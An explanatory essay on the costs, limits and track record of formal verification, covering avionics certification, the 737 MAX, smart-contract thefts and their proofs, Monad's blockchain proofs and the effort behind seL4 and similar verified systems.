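Dassault Aviation has used proofs experimentally since 2004 on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets. The aim was to show that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred conditions in the software, most of them limits on the range of a value. Testing this would have been costly and inconclusive, so engineers had always argued it by hand. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the conditions, and automatic provers handled the rest.

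Setting up the analysis took about one person-month, and so did the manual work it replaced. Dassault therefore saved nothing on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one, until a major change in the algorithms required a new setup. These modest savings are the most clearly documented in the avionics cases. The comparison is between proofs and manual analysis, so it does not show how much a company saves by dropping tests. Several of the people reporting these successes had a stake in them. Moy works for a company that sells proof tools, and Ledinot represented Dassault in the group that wrote DO-333.

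In 2012, NASA commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins to give other companies and certification authorities examples to follow. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system and show what evidence each method can produce for DO-178C's objectives. They did not take the system through full certification, so they could not report how long an authority would need to accept such evidence or what it would reject.

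### The 737 MAX and the limits of certification

DO-178C ensures, as far as it can, that software meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are right. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no fatal accident since 1992 had been attributed to software that implemented its requirements wrongly, and that faults in deployed systems tend to be in the requirements.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor reported too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

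In their final report on the first crash, published in October 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, although the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines. In its hazard assessment, Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major". Only a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" rating would have required Boeing to do more rigorous failure analyses.

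In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that when Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots in a simulator, it reproduced the unwanted stabilizer movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. The pilots therefore did not face the other warnings that the failure would set off. A joint review by international aviation authorities found that the certification documents submitted to the US regulator had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

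These findings concern what Boeing intended MCAS to do and how it judged the risks. A contract could have required the software to push the nose down whenever the sensor reported too steep an angle in manual flight with the flaps up. Code that met this contract would have done so even when the sensor was faulty, and a proof would have confirmed that the code was correct. A model of the whole system, like the one ClearSy built for the New York subway, could have exposed the danger, but only if someone had thought to include sensor failures and a rule that no single failure may repeatedly push the nose down. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

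The MAX also had a fault of the kind that DO-178C is supposed to prevent. Boeing's requirements called for every aircraft to display a warning when its two sensors disagreed, but the display software activated the warning only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing noticed in 2017, after deliveries had begun. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor in the first crash, because a working one could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor. An attempt to prove that the software met Boeing's original requirement would have failed and revealed the mismatch, if the requirement had reached the display programmers intact.

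### Rules for trained networks

A neural network that finds the runway in camera images runs on ordinary code, and engineers can test or prove that this code does its arithmetic correctly. But whether the network recognises a runway also depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and several of DO-178C's assumptions do not hold for weights.

- **Requirements.** Nobody can write low-level requirements that state, for every possible image, whether it shows a runway. Developers supply labelled examples instead, so the training data take over part of the role of the requirements.
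- **Traceability.** Engineers generally cannot link an individual weight to a requirement or identify weights that serve no required purpose.
- **Coverage.** A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. One test can execute every statement, so full statement coverage reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned.
- **Changes.** After an ordinary repair, engineers can often limit their checks to the parts it affects. Retraining can change every weight at once.

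The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to fill this gap with what it calls learning assurance. In its March 2024 concept paper, the agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the network will perform well on data it has not seen. The paper is non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

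In November 2025 EASA moved towards formal rules with a proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, which was open for comment until February 2026. It planned a further proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. A separate joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE covers the detailed engineering process. It is known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, and was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. Both EASA's concept paper and the draft standard deal with models whose training ends before approval, so neither provides a way to approve a system that keeps learning in flight.

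## Verifying smart contracts that attackers can rob

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement. The contract can hold money and pay it out by its own rules, with no bank to approve or reverse a payment. Some exchanges and lending services run on smart contracts, mostly on Ethereum.

Many smart contracts have only a few hundred lines of code, which makes them good candidates for proof. But their proofs face a more severe test than proofs about trains or aircraft, because anyone can read the code, rehearse an attack on a private copy of the blockchain and keep whatever they steal. The owners often cannot change a contract once it is live.

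### The DAO

In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. The fault was re-entrancy. As the Vyperlang team, which develops the contract language Vyper, explains, Ethereum runs only one program at a time, and a contract that calls another waits until the second one finishes. Paying a contract can also run that contract's code, which can call back into the waiting contract while its records are out of date. This simplified function has the fault:

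```
withdraw():
    amount := credit[caller]
    pay amount to caller
    credit[caller] := 0
```

Suppose the contract holds 100 coins and owes 10 to the attacker and 90 to other people.

1. The attacker calls `withdraw`, and the contract pays out 10 coins.
2. The payment starts the attacker's code, which calls `withdraw` again. The last line has not yet run, so the attacker's credit is still 10, and the contract pays another 10.
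3. The attacker's code repeats this until the contract is empty. Only then do the waiting calls finish and set the credit to 0.

In the DAO, the attacker re-entered the function that let investors split off their share of the fund, according to Category Labs, the developer of a blockchain called Monad. An invariant that excludes the theft is:

coins held ≥ sum of all credits

In most programs an invariant may fail in the middle of a function, as long as it holds again at the end. In a smart contract it must also hold whenever the contract runs someone else's code. After the first payment the contract holds 90 coins but the credits still add up to 100, so a proof of the invariant would have failed at that line. If the function sets the credit to 0 before paying, both totals are 90 when the attacker's code starts, and a second call pays nothing.

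A function needs a lock if it must get a result from another contract before it can update its records, because reordering its lines doesn't help. The lock makes any second call fail until the first has finished.

### Three ways to prove a contract correct

Ethereum runs contracts as bytecode, which a compiler produces from source code. Researchers have used the K framework to formally define what every bytecode instruction does, and a general-purpose prover uses this definition to prove statements about a particular contract. Because the proofs are about the bytecode itself, they require trust in the formal definition instead of the compiler.

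The security company Certora sells a prover that checks smart contracts against written rules. An engineer might write a rule that swapping one currency for another and back never yields a profit. The prover considers every possible amount and either confirms the rule or returns a counterexample. It can fail on complicated arithmetic, so engineers sometimes simplify the calculations first or use tests instead.

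Facebook created the language Move for a planned digital currency and designed it to make programs easier to verify. Move programs cannot copy a value that represents money or lose it by accident. In the original design, a contract also could not call code chosen at run time, which ruled out attacks like the one on the DAO. Programmers write specifications next to the code, and the Move Prover uses a solver to check that the code meets them.

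### Ethereum's deposit contract

People who want to help run Ethereum must first lock up ether, usually 32, as security by sending it to the deposit contract. *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* describes how Park, Zhang and Rosu verified that contract with the K framework before it went live.

The contract summarizes all deposits in a single hash, a short code that depends on all of the data. It hashes each deposit, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The resulting tree has room for 2^32 deposits, too many to store, so the contract keeps two lists of 32 hashes and uses the binary digits of the deposit count to choose which hashes to combine at each level.

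Park and colleagues first proved that this shortcut gives the same root as building the whole tree, and then that the bytecode follows the algorithm. The source code's roughly 100 lines compile to about 3,000 instructions. The proofs took seven person-weeks, two for the algorithm and five for the bytecode. About a fifth of the bytecode work was redoing proofs after repairs. The engineers all had doctorates in formal methods.

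They found four faults:

- **A full tree looked empty.** In a tree with room for four deposits, the algorithm reads the last two binary digits of the count. Four is 100 in binary, so both digits are 0, just as they are when there are no deposits. The engineers had read the code and thought it correct until their proof failed. The full-size tree could never fill up, because there is too little ether in existence, but the developers still changed the contract to accept one deposit fewer.
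- **A function returned a wrong byte.** The Vyper compiler put a stray value where the standard requires zeros, which could have misled other contracts.
- **The contract accepted malformed deposits.** A request of 196 bytes instead of 356 produced a worthless entry, and the depositor would have lost the money.
- **A future price rise could have blocked all deposits.** The compiler attached a fixed fee to one built-in operation. If Ethereum had raised the price of that operation, the contract would have rejected every deposit.

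The engineers missed the last fault at first because they had specified the contract's behaviour only under current prices. It was discovered when the contract's developers went through the formal specification with them.

The developers rewrote the contract in Solidity, Ethereum's main language, partly because of doubts about the Vyper compiler. eth2book's *The Deposit Contract* dates the second verification to June 2020 and the launch to 14 October 2020. Park and colleagues had proved part of the algorithm only on paper. *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (Cassez, 2021) gave a fully machine-checked proof.

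The contract now holds a large fraction of all ether, and no theft from it is known. But it has no function that pays money out, so no call an attacker makes can reduce its balance. Its record is therefore weak evidence about the security of contracts that trade or lend.

### What had been proved before each theft

In July 2023 attackers stole about $70 million from projects that used the exchange Curve. Friendly hackers used the same fault to rescue funds, which reduced the loss to about $52 million, according to *Explained* (Behnke, 2023). The programmers had protected the contracts with locks, and two functions that name the same lock are supposed to exclude each other. But three versions of the Vyper compiler gave each function its own lock, so an attacker could enter one function while another was waiting.

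The Vyperlang team had corrected the compiler in November 2021. The first of the two repairs was described as a fix for wasted storage, and nobody realised that contracts already in use were exposed, so nobody warned their owners. There is no sign that anyone had proved anything about the affected contracts. A proof about their source code would not have helped, because the source code used the locks correctly. An attempt to prove that the bytecode matched the source would have failed if it covered the locks.

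The attack on the exchange Balancer is the clearest case of theft from partly verified code. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $125 million from Balancer and projects that had copied its code, and about $45 million was reportedly recovered, according to BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026).

A Balancer pool holds several currencies and sells shares in itself. When a trader asks for a certain amount of a currency, the pool multiplies that amount by an exchange rate and rounds down before working out the price. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, give typical numbers from the attack. The trader asked for 17 of the currency's smallest units at a rate of about 1.058. The product is 17.99, but the pool rounded it to 17 and so charged for about 5.5% too little. In a normal trade of billions of units, the same rounding makes no noticeable difference.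 The attack went as follows:

1. Balancer lets a trader run up debts during a batch of swaps and settle them at the end. The attacker used shares obtained on credit to buy almost everything in a pool, leaving tiny balances.
2. The attacker then repeated a cycle of three swaps. The first prepared the balances, the second took 17 of the remaining 18 units at the wrong price, and the third restored the balances for another round. Each cycle made the pool's shares appear less valuable.
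3. The attacker bought back the shares at the reduced price, settled the debt and kept the difference.

Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) reports that in 2022 the company had proved two properties of these pools: users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total, and nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. Neither property restricts the price of a swap, so both can hold while swaps drain the pool. Certora says two other properties would have exposed the fault: swapping a currency for another and back never yields a profit, and no operation reduces the value of a share. But stating these properties might not have been enough, because Certora also says its proofs had simplified the pool's mathematics, which can hide small rounding errors.

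The code also relied on an assumption that stopped being true in 2021. A comment said the rounding was harmless unless later code replaced the scaling function, and pools added that year replaced it. OpenZeppelin's audits did not cover those pools. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says the firm reported the rounding problem in a related type of pool in October 2021 but could not tell whether it was exploitable. When the firm reviewed the pools that were later robbed, the agreed scope excluded the library containing the mathematics.

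In April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues tokens backed by ether. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) finds no bug in the contract. The contract released tokens whenever a message arrived with a valid signature, and its settings required only one signer, which the attacker compromised. Other contracts still accepted the stolen tokens as collateral, so the attacker could borrow against them. A proof that those contracts lend only against sufficient collateral could have remained valid throughout.

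Assumptions about prices can fail in a similar way. A contract may correctly limit each loan to the value of the borrower's collateral and still lose its money if the borrower can manipulate the collateral's reported price.

| Case | What had been proved | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Nothing known | Missing property: the records must be correct before outside code runs |
| Curve, 2023 | Nothing known | Faulty tool: the compiler |
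| Balancer, 2025 | Two properties of the pool's shares | Missing property: swaps must not reduce the value of a share |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | Nothing known, though it had passed an audit | False assumption: the only signer is honest |
| THEO, 2026 | Nothing known, though it had passed three audits | Unclear: apparently a fault in a link between blockchains |

The THEO theft, in which the attacker created 19 million tokens, comes from Chowdhary (2026), in *Audited three times, exploited anyway*.

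Proofs about a contract also assume that the cryptography beneath it is secure. Researchers at the Ethereum Foundation have warned that a mathematical curve used by the payment-mixing service Tornado Cash is no longer safe. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that the service's contracts held about $491 million at the time and that nobody can change them, so users could protect their money only by withdrawing it.

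### Monad's proofs and the code that departed from them

The software that runs a blockchain needs as much care as the contracts on it, because a failure that stops the software also stops every contract. Category Labs began verifying the riskiest parts of the Monad blockchain's software in early 2025.

Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before running them, and they do so using account balances that are three blocks old. By the time a transaction runs, its sender may have spent the money for the fee, and a transaction that cannot pay its fee halts the whole chain. Monad therefore reserves up to 10 MON, its currency, in each account. Category Labs wanted to prove that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fee when it runs. In May 2026, a violation of a similar property halted Sui, a blockchain whose contracts are written in Move.

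The proof, written in Rocq in July 2025, took four person-weeks. It covered a model of the design because nobody had written the code yet. It exposed an error in the design document, which required checking the reserve in the sender's account only. But if Alice has authorised a contract to spend from her account, Bob can send a transaction that calls the contract and empties her account. The corrected design checks every account whose balance has changed, except contract accounts.

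Programmers then implemented the design, and a computer on the test network crashed because a transaction could not pay its fee. The proof was still valid for the model, but the code had departed from it:

1. Monad runs transactions in parallel on provisional balances and afterwards checks the balances it relied on.
2. Most operations need to know only that a balance is large enough. A new feature therefore recorded a minimum, such as "at least 1 MON", instead of the exact balance.
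3. Code that depended on the exact balance now had to record that itself. Other programmers were writing the reserve check at the same time, and they did not know this.
4. The reserve check could therefore approve a transaction on the basis of an outdated balance.

Only certain interleavings triggered the fault, so the other computers kept running. Category Labs fixed it long before the public launch and later proved that the C++ function for the reserve check matches the model. The company says this proof would have caught the fault.

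Another proof about C++ code exposed a function that read past the end of one 32-byte array into the next, which is undefined behavior in C++. Claude Opus 4.8 missed both faults when Category Labs asked it to review the code in June 2026. It found the reserve-check fault only after being given a formal specification and asked for a counterexample.

The proofs leave large gaps. A second part of the fee check, written in Rust, has no proof, and the proof about the model assumes seven properties of how transactions run. Category Labs has also proved that running transactions in parallel gives the same result as running them in order, but only for a simplified version of the code from before February 2025.

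Category Labs checked the contract that manages Monad's validators by running generated tests and comparing the code's behavior with a model's. It also planted bugs in the code to see whether the tests would catch them. Its *From invariants to oracles* describes one bug that the tests missed because they never created enough validators to reach the 256th position in a table.

### How attackers change the value of a proof

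Nobody takes 17 units from a Balancer pool of 18 by accident, but an attacker can create that situation as often as it is profitable. Balancer therefore can't use the argument Intel could make about the Pentium's division bug, that a typical user would meet it once in 27,000 years. The risk of attack strengthens the case for proof over testing, since a proof covers such inputs too.

Attackers also choose which weakness to use. According to Trail of Bits, the largest thefts of 2021 came from stolen keys, faulty access controls and compromised websites. As major projects closed these easier routes, attackers turned to arithmetic errors. They used a rounding fault to empty the lending service Hundred Finance in 2023, and the same fault led to large losses at Sonne Finance in 2024. Thieves may look for another weakness when engineers prove part of a system correct, whereas the faults in a train's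 software do not move elsewhere. Proving a property will therefore probably save less money than the past thefts it would have prevented suggest.

Much of the money is also stolen in ways that no proof about a contract could prevent. Bonuccelli reports in *Beyond the Audit* that operational failures, such as mishandled keys, accounted for two-thirds of the losses in a sample of 135 thefts, so perfect contracts would have prevented at most about a third. The exchange Drift lost $285 million in April 2026 after attackers spent weeks deceiving the people who held its keys.

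Runtime Verification proposes modelling the whole system, including signers and servers, and asking what happens if an attacker takes over each part. The company says such a model of KelpDAO would have shown that a single compromised signer could release everything. This claim is plausible, but the company sells this service and was writing after the theft. A simple rule against relying on one signer would also have addressed this weakness.

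Customers may also read more into a proof than it supports. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) explains that the firm uses formal methods to find faults but claims only limited assurance, because an audit of a few weeks rarely leaves time to connect a model to the deployed code. AI-written models add to the risk. Tolmach and Klaus warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that such a model may assume that outside code never calls back into the contract, which would hide the DAO's fault from any proof based on that model.

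### Do verified contracts lose less money?

The available statistics don't show whether formal verification reduces theft. *3,63 miliarde furate din crypto, deși platformele aveau audituri* (Mares, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency platforms lost $3.63 billion between January 2025 and July 2026, and that 88% of it came from platforms that had passed independent audits. Whether audited platforms fared worse depends on how much money they held. If they held 95% of all deposits, the unaudited platforms lost about 2.6 times as much per dollar deposited. If they held 80%, the audited platforms lost about 1.8 times as much. The figures also include losses from stolen keys and cover audits in general, most of which involve no proof.

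A useful comparison of verified and unverified contracts would start from a list of all contracts above a certain size, robbed or not. For each contract, it would need the amount held over time, the properties proved, the exact version they applied to and the cause of any loss. Researchers would then have to compare similar contracts, because teams that pay for proofs are probably more careful in other ways, which would make proofs look better than they are. Those teams may also hold more money and attract better attackers, which would have the opposite effect. The comparison would have to run for years, because a few thefts dominate the totals. KelpDAO and Drift together lost $577 million in one month.

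Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Verification companies could start by releasing a complete list of the contracts they have worked on, with the properties they proved for each contract and any later thefts from it. Certora's account of Balancer contains this information for one contract, and Certora published it only because the contract had been robbed.

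## Estimating what a proof costs to write and to maintain

A company considering a proof needs to know how many people it will occupy, for how long, and how much of the proof they will have to redo each time the code changes. Few projects have published these figures. The table covers proofs that people wrote, in some cases with a lot of help from automatic solvers.

| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof-to-code ratio | Person-years |
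|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, correctness proof of 2009 | 8,500 | 165,000 | 19 | 11 |
| CertiKOS hypervisor, multicore version | 6,500 | 95,000 | 15 | 2 |
| Ironclad, a set of secure network applications | 7,000 | 33,000 | 5 | 3 |
| CompCert compiler, 2009 | About 10,000 | About 32,000 | 3 | 3 |
| BilbyFs file system, two operations only | 500 | 7,500 | 15 | About 0.3 |
| SHA-256 and a companion algorithm | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | Not given |

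The sizes of the first three systems come from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post by Gernot Heiser of the seL4 project. Huang and colleagues give the effort for CertiKOS and Ironclad, and Heiser's older post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) gives the figures for BilbyFs.

The amount of proof per line of code is a poor measure of effort. CertiKOS has almost as much as seL4, but Huang and colleagues list less than a fifth as many person-years for it.

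### Why the ratios are hard to compare

Heiser calls the proof-to-code ratio meaningless and explains why using a function that sorts a list of numbers. Suppose an engineer proves that the output has the same length as the input and is in ascending order. A function that ignores the numbers in the input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would meet both conditions. The engineer can add that every number in the output must occur in the input, but a function that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] would still pass. To exclude it, the engineer must also prove that each number occurs equally often in both lists. Each added condition makes the proof longer while the code stays the same, so a high ratio may mean that the engineers proved more.

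The ranking changes when proof size is divided by the size of the specification instead. seL4 has 34 lines of proof for each line of specification, CertiKOS has 68, and Ironclad has about 9.5.

Automation lowers the ratio without weakening the result. Ironclad's engineers wrote annotations and left most of the reasoning to a solver, whereas seL4's engineers guided Isabelle through the proof. Heiser estimates from a handful of systems that the ratios for the two styles differ by roughly a factor of five, though he doesn't claim that this figure can be used to predict anything. He adds that solvers can handle only much simpler specifications.

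Effort counts also omit reused work. Huang and colleagues list one person-year for an earlier, single-core CertiKOS and two for the multicore version, but a team starting from nothing has no earlier version to build on.

There isn't even an agreed way to count lines. seL4's proof is often quoted at 200,000 lines, which includes proofs that tools generated. Huang and colleagues list 85,000 lines for Ironclad, while Heiser counts 7,000 lines of code. CompCert's proof-to-code ratio depends on what counts as proof. *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* (Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues) attributes 44% of CompCert's text to proofs in the narrow sense and 24% to the compiler and the definitions of its languages, a ratio of 1.8. If everything outside that 24% counts as proof, the ratio is 3.2.

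### What seL4 cost

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) has the most detailed accounts of any large proof. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The correctness proof took 20.5:

| Part of the correctness proof | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tools, libraries and a formal model of C | 9 |
| The two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
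| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |

The last two rows add up to the 11 person-years that the group regards as specific to seL4. The kernel and proof together took 22.7 person-years and cost $362 per line of code, which works out to about $140,000 per person-year.

Later proofs built on this one. The integrity theorem took only 7.4 person-months, because the group could prove it about the abstract specification and use refinement to extend the result to the code. They estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken ten times as long. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, and nearly half of that was spent rewriting the abstract specification so that refinement would preserve the property. With the proof about the machine code and some smaller pieces, the total by 2014 was about 31 person-years.

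The group compares its $362 per line with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified at level 6 of the Common Criteria, a seven-level international standard for security evaluation. Their 2009 paper misprinted the $1,000 as $10,000. They conclude that a proof is cheaper than conventional high-assurance development and gives more assurance. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, admits that the comparison is not entirely fair because the Common Criteria concern security rather than functional correctness, and certification involves more than verification. The $1,000 figure is also weakly supported. Heiser's 2016 post attributes a figure of that size to Green Hills, a company that sells a competing kernel, and nobody has published the accounts behind it.

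Dollar figures for seL4 also vary, so person-years are the safer unit. In 2010 Klein gave $700 per line for the whole project and under $350 for the part specific to the kernel. He counted 25 person-years, including abandoned work, but most of the difference from the 2014 figure comes from the price of labour, since his numbers work out to roughly $240,000 per person-year.

The group expects that a similar kernel would now take 8 person-years, 6 for the proof and 2 for the kernel, or $127 per line. A standard cost model puts an ordinary kernel of this size, with no assurance, at 4 person-years, which is why people often say that verification only doubles the cost. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, instead gives a factor of five, which is closer to what the group spent. The factor of two is a forecast, and Klein's version of it assumed the same team. It also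 depends on the cost model, which overestimated seL4's own development by about 80%. The kernel took 2.2 person-years, so a repeat with the proof would take nearly four times as much effort.

BilbyFs, a file system, was an attempt to reduce the effort of verification. Its developers wrote it in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C matches the source, so people had to prove only that the source meets the specification. The two verified operations took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The larger one still needed 19 lines of proof per line of code, the same as seL4, and BilbyFs used about twice as much processor time as a file system written by hand in C. In 2016 Heiser was confident that verified software would cost no more than ordinary software within a few years. By 2025 he did not expect anyone to verify a system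 like seL4 at much lower cost soon. Both forecasts are about verification by people and conventional solvers, not by AI systems that write proofs.

### Predicting the size of a proof

A manager would like to estimate a proof's cost before the work starts. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues looked for a way to do this by studying 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from six Isabelle projects, four of which are parts of the seL4 proof (*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, 2015). Matichuk gives the details in *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018).

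The study measured the size of a statement by counting the distinct definitions needed to understand it, including those used by other definitions. It measured the size of a proof by counting the lines needed to prove the statement and every lemma it depends on within the project.

This count can mislead because it includes definitions that the proof never uses. If C is a property that rests on 303 definitions, the statement "C or not C" has a size of 305, although proving it doesn't require knowing what C means. Matichuk and colleagues therefore also calculated an idealised size, which leaves out those unused definitions and is 2 for this statement.

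In all six projects, proof size y grew roughly with the square of the idealised statement size x. For the invariants of seL4's abstract specification, the best-fitting curve is

y = 0.04325x² − 4.399x + 100.4

The formula accounts for 93.7% of the variation in proof size (R² = 0.937). It gives about 34,900 lines for the final theorem in this part, which has a size of 949. The actual proof has 32,214 lines.

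The other projects fit less well. The next table puts the size of each project's final theorem into the formula fitted to that project.

| Project | R² | Coefficient of x² | Size of final theorem | Lines from the formula | Actual lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, invariants | 0.937 | 0.043 | 949 | 34,900 | 32,214 |
| seL4, executable to abstract specification | 0.799 | 0.017 | 1,746 | 57,100 | 67,856 |
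| seL4, integrity | 0.889 | 0.006 | 1,083 | 6,100 | 8,116 |
| seL4, confidentiality | 0.730 | 0.008 | 1,323 | 9,200 | 19,579 |
| JinjaThreads, a Java-like language | 0.694 | 0.117 | 453 | 16,900 | 39,821 |
| A solver for logical formulas | 0.802 | 4.123 | 57 | 9,200 | 21,788 |

In the last three rows the formula gives less than half the true length, even though Matichuk had fitted it to data that included these proofs. A manager with a new project would be worse off, because the coefficients differ by a factor of almost 700, which makes a formula from one project useless for another. Nobody can calculate the idealised size until the proof is finished. The plain count is available early, but its R² ranges from 0.154 to 0.845. The lowest value comes from the confidentiality proof, where many lemmas mention the whole kernel specification without using it.

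Blanchette and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 215 entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs. Only 50 had an R² above 0.7. The best fits were mostly software verification projects, so the square law may hold for that kind of work and not for mathematics in general. No such formula could hold for every proof. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line but took more than 350 years to prove, and a programmer could write a short program that is correct only if the theorem is true.

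The quadratic relationship has a plausible explanation. If every piece of code must preserve every property, engineers working on a system with n properties and k pieces of code have n × k things to prove. A system ten times larger tends to have ten times as many of both, and so about a hundred times as many things to prove.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and that the size of seL4's specification grows in proportion to the code. Together, these results support Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of code size, so a system ten times the size of seL4 would need 1,100 person-years instead of 11. Matichuk expects a system of 100,000 lines of code to need tens of millions of lines of proof. Such estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, and the studies behind them measured slightly different things.

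The estimate is much lower if the system can be divided into independent parts. Ten parts, each as complex as seL4, would take 10 × 11 = 110 person-years, plus the work of proving that they fit together. CompCert benefits from being divided into separate passes. Between 2009 and 2018 its text grew by a factor of 2.4 while the total effort only doubled. So a system's structure can affect the budget more than its size does.

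### How a small change breaks many proofs

Suppose a kernel's scheduler picks threads from a list, with the invariant that every thread in the list can run. When a thread has to wait for a message, one line of code removes it from the list. A programmer deletes this line because the message usually arrives soon and the thread would have to go straight back in. The scheduler already skips threads that can't run, so the program still works.

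But the invariant is now false, and every proof that contains the step "this thread is in the list, so it can run" fails. The engineer has to find a weaker invariant, such as "every thread that can run is in the list", and use it to repair those proofs. Every other kernel operation must also preserve the new invariant. With 80 invariants and 50 operations, changing the code of one operation reopens up to 80 proof obligations, and changing one invariant reopens 50, plus every proof that relied on it.

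seL4's developers made the opposite change. Their kernel used to leave waiting threads in the list, which could delay the scheduler when there were many of them, so they redesigned it to keep only threads that can run. The redesign consisted of small edits in many places and took nine person-months to verify. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* reports the effort for several other changes.

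| Change to seL4 | Work on the proof |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation, about a day to program | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones, a day to program | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Fast path for short messages | 5 person-months |
| Single-use capabilities for replying to a message, under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |
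| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, which changed 12% of the prototype's code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years, 32% of the effort until then |

The reply capabilities needed roughly five times as much proof work per changed line as the much larger change in the last row. They broke existing invariants because the kernel now had to create and delete capabilities in the middle of other operations, where the conditions for doing so safely did not always hold. The new features mostly did not affect existing invariants.

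Some of this work saves effort elsewhere. Because they knew the invariants, the developers could shorten one optimisation from about 20 lines to one. They also point out that the verified code no longer needs one common kind of change, fixing implementation errors.

### Keeping code and proof together

seL4 still has only about 10,000 lines of C, but its proofs have grown from 200,000 lines in 2009 to more than a million by the time of Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*. Most of the growth comes from new properties and new processor families. Every addition to the proofs is also something that a later change can break.

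The group reruns all its proofs automatically after each change, as other teams rerun tests, to find which proofs need repair. Programmers try out new ideas in an experimental branch and move them to the main version only after talking to the proof engineers, because someone must then update the proofs.

The verified version therefore tends to lag behind the unverified one. In 2014 the fastest unverified seL4 delivered a short message in 188 processor cycles, while the verified one needed 227. The group could have verified the faster code, but the gains were small, specific to one processor and likely to change again. The comparison also slightly overstates the unverified code's advantage. Proving an early fast path exposed missing checks, which raised its time from 224 cycles to 259 before further optimisation. A customer who wants the newest features or the highest speed may have to accept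 unverified code.

Amazon has made proofs part of ordinary development for s2n, its library implementing TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It reruns the proofs whenever a programmer changes the code, as Chudnov and colleagues described in 2018. The main tool, SAW, derives formulas from the C code, much as Intel's symbolic simulator does from a circuit, and solvers compare them with the specification. If a programmer rewrites a function without changing its results, the proof often still succeeds without human help. Changes to the function's arguments or data structures are more likely to require an engineer to update the proof.

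Proofs that are easy to rerun can still take a lot of work to write. Huang and colleagues list more than three person-years for about 700 lines of s2n, three times the effort per line of seL4.

Researchers have also tried to automate the repairs. Talia Ringer and colleagues built tools for Rocq that adapt old proofs to new definitions. If a programmer changes how a program represents a list, and each old list corresponds to exactly one new list, a tool can use this correspondence to convert proofs about the old form into proofs about the new one. This removes a lot of tedious work, but it only works if the old theorems are still true in their new form. seL4's reply capabilities made some of its earlier theorems false, and people had to work out what was true instead.

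Matichuk aims to make proofs less fragile. His language Eisbach lets Isabelle users package a common pattern of reasoning as a single command. When a definition changes, they can often update the command once instead of correcting every proof that follows the pattern. He applied Eisbach to existing seL4 proofs and reports that they became much shorter.

### Drawing up a budget

These figures can't supply a price per line for a new project, but they do suggest how a team can work out its own.

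1. **Choose the property.** Freedom from run-time errors may need only a static analyser and time to clear its alarms. Functional correctness needs a full specification. If security theorems will follow, it is usually worth proving functional correctness first, as seL4's integrity proof shows.
2. **Write the specification and measure it.** Note which parts depend on one another. If almost everything does, simplify the design before going further, because this affects the cost more than any choice of tool.
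3. **Prove a sample.** Pick a part that is typical in difficulty and record the hours. Suppose a fifth of the specification takes two person-months. If the parts are independent, the whole should take about 10. If effort grows with the square of the size, it will take about 50. The truth probably lies in between, and a sponsor should see both numbers.
4. **List the changes expected each year.** Separate local changes from those that alter an invariant. For a proof that took 30 person-months, 20 local changes at two to three days each come to two or three person-months. One change as disruptive as seL4's reply capabilities, at 17% of the original effort, adds about five. Maintenance would then cost roughly a quarter of the original proof every year.
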